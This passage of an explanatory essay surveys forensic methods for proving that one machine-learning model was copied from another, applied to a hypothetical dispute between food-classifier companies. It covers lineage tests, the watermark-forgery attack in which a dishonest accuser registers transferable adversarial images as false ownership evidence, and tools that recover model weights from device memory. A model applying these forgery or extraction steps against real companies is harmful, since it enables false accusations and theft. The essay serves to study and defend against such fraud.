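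Some tests don't distinguish copying a private model from starting with the same public one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models came from separate random starting weights, which correctly identified every related pair among 21 models. Such a test would also correctly flag the models of two honest companies that downloaded the same checkpoint, since those models share starting weights. Comparing outputs can mislead even when models have no common ancestor. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that one output-based test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for independence between two language models, although they had been trained separately, on similar data.

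*Attesting Model Lineage* comes closer to the problem with image classifiers. It takes the difference between a suspected parent and child, applies it to the parent's starting weights, and checks whether the resulting model accounts for what the child has forgotten or changed. Using the weights of both models, the method found 98 to 100 percent of descendants and wrongly flagged 0 to 3 percent of other models. It was also good at distinguishing parents from more distant ancestors. However, innocent siblings were not tested separately, so the low error rates may not apply to them.

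*Holmes* tries to remove what related models have in common. The owner fine-tunes a reference model from the same public checkpoint on only part of its photographs. It also makes a damaged version of its own model by teaching it wrong labels for some of the photographs it had learned best. A small classifier then learns which differences in output are specific to the owner's model. The method identified all six kinds of copy on both datasets and did not flag any independent models. Without the reference model, it wrongly flagged an independent model as a copy. The independent models started from a different CLIP checkpoint and were trained on different data, so they were easier to tell from copies than they would be in a dispute between two food companies that used the same backbone.

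If the backbones are frozen, only the heads are worth comparing. Heads may be similar without copying, because similar photographs lead towards similar best solutions. To see how much similarity to expect, an investigator could train several heads on the same backbone with food photographs from other sources. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. If the operator had mislabelled a batch of gyoza photographs as ramen, a competitor whose classifier made the same unusual mistake would need to explain why. A competitor that did not copy can respond with its own photographs, training logs and dated versions of the model.

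### Accusing the wrong company

If one of 50 competitors' models is a copy, a test that catches 99 percent of copies and wrongly flags 3 percent of other models will produce on average about one correct accusation and 1.5 false ones. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool can make, so it reports a parent model only when the estimated probability is at least 90 percent. The tool made no false accusations in 107 difficult comparisons of unrelated language models, but its true error rate could still be nearly 3 percent.

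In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of two language models, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The figure was hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. That range would be the wrong baseline for two companies that openly use the same checkpoint, because their models are related even if neither company copied the other.

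An accuser may also be dishonest. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six. In their attack, a hypothetical accuser trains a model and several independent ones for the same task, then alters pictures so that all the models make the same kinds of mistake on them. The accuser registers these pictures as its watermark or fingerprint, with a timestamp, before the victim's model exists. Because adversarial examples often transfer between models, the victim's model later makes many of the registered mistakes too.

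The table shows CIFAR-10 results for five of the schemes when the accuser and victim used different architectures and training pictures. The moderate threshold is the average of the match rates of independent models and true copies. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among true copies.

| Ownership scheme | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
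| Watermark on unrelated images | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Watermark tied to normal features (EWE) | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Watermark hidden in ordinary-looking images | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Watermark in altered answers (DAWN) | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Fingerprint from altered images | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

Every false claim passed the moderate threshold, and three passed the strict one. Dataset inference, which uses a different measure, also failed at both levels. The hidden watermark and DAWN both resisted at the strict threshold in this test, although Liu and colleagues say that only the hidden watermark did. In another test, against Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service, the match rate was about 68 percent, enough to pass the strict threshold for all five schemes. Making the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting training the accuser's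 models. *FIT-Print* later showed that false claims also work against three methods that compare models' outputs more broadly.

Public backbones could make this fraud easier, because images that disrupt a frozen backbone can mislead many classifiers built on it. A dishonest accuser might make one set of images for a popular checkpoint and use them against every company that had downloaded it. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

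Their most practical defence is for the judge to train independent models and reject any claim that also matches those models. For the food dispute, these should include models fine-tuned from the same public checkpoint. The judge could also generate the test pictures so that the accuser can't choose them, but this would not work for DAWN or dataset inference. Hardening the victim's model against adversarial examples cut the match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The reduced match rate is still above the moderate threshold for the simplest watermark.

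### Recovering a model from a device

Investigators may be able to examine the competitor's classifier directly if they can seize a device it runs on. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that recovers models from snapshots of a computer's main and graphics memory. The tool finds the object that represents the model and follows its links to each layer. It then locates the matching blocks of weights, many of which are in graphics memory, and rebuilds the model on another computer. It recovered all 30 test models, which had up to 94 million weights, and the copies the researchers checked were as accurate as the originals.

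This works on encrypted files because software normally has to decrypt a model before running it, but it does not work if the hardware also encrypts the memory. It also requires access to the machine, which is much easier to get for a phone or a car than for a company's server. The method recovers the model but does not determine where it came from.

*Achieving Zen*, presented by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues in February 2026, adds a way to identify a model's public base. Their tool, ZEN, recovers the program code as well as the network's structure, then compares both with a library of known models. It attributed all 21 test systems correctly, but only 14 of these were customised, and the other seven were the base models themselves. No errors in 14 cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as 19 percent. The library also always contained the right base, so the tests don't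 show how often ZEN would name a base when the right one is missing.

ZEN compares the structure and code of models, not the values of their weights. It attributes Llama 3 to Llama 2 on that basis, which does not show that Meta trained Llama 3 from Llama 2's weights. If two companies each trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, ZEN could attribute one model to the other.

ZEN is better suited to disputes about code. Oygenblik and colleagues imagine a case in which Ultralytics, the company behind the object detector YOLOv8, suspects another product of breaching its licence, and they use YOLOv10, a legitimate extension of YOLOv8, as the suspect. YOLOv10's structure scored only 0.34 for similarity to YOLOv8, but its code scored 0.92, and ZEN found Ultralytics modules in memory. That would be useful evidence of which code a product contains, though a court would still have to decide whether the licence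 allowed the code to be used.

For the food service, an investigator could use the 2024 method to recover the competitor's weights, subtract the public checkpoint, and compare the difference with the operator's changes to that checkpoint. Even if the two heads matched closely, the operator would also need access logs, query records or testimony to show whether the competitor stole the file or calculated the head from the service's outputs.
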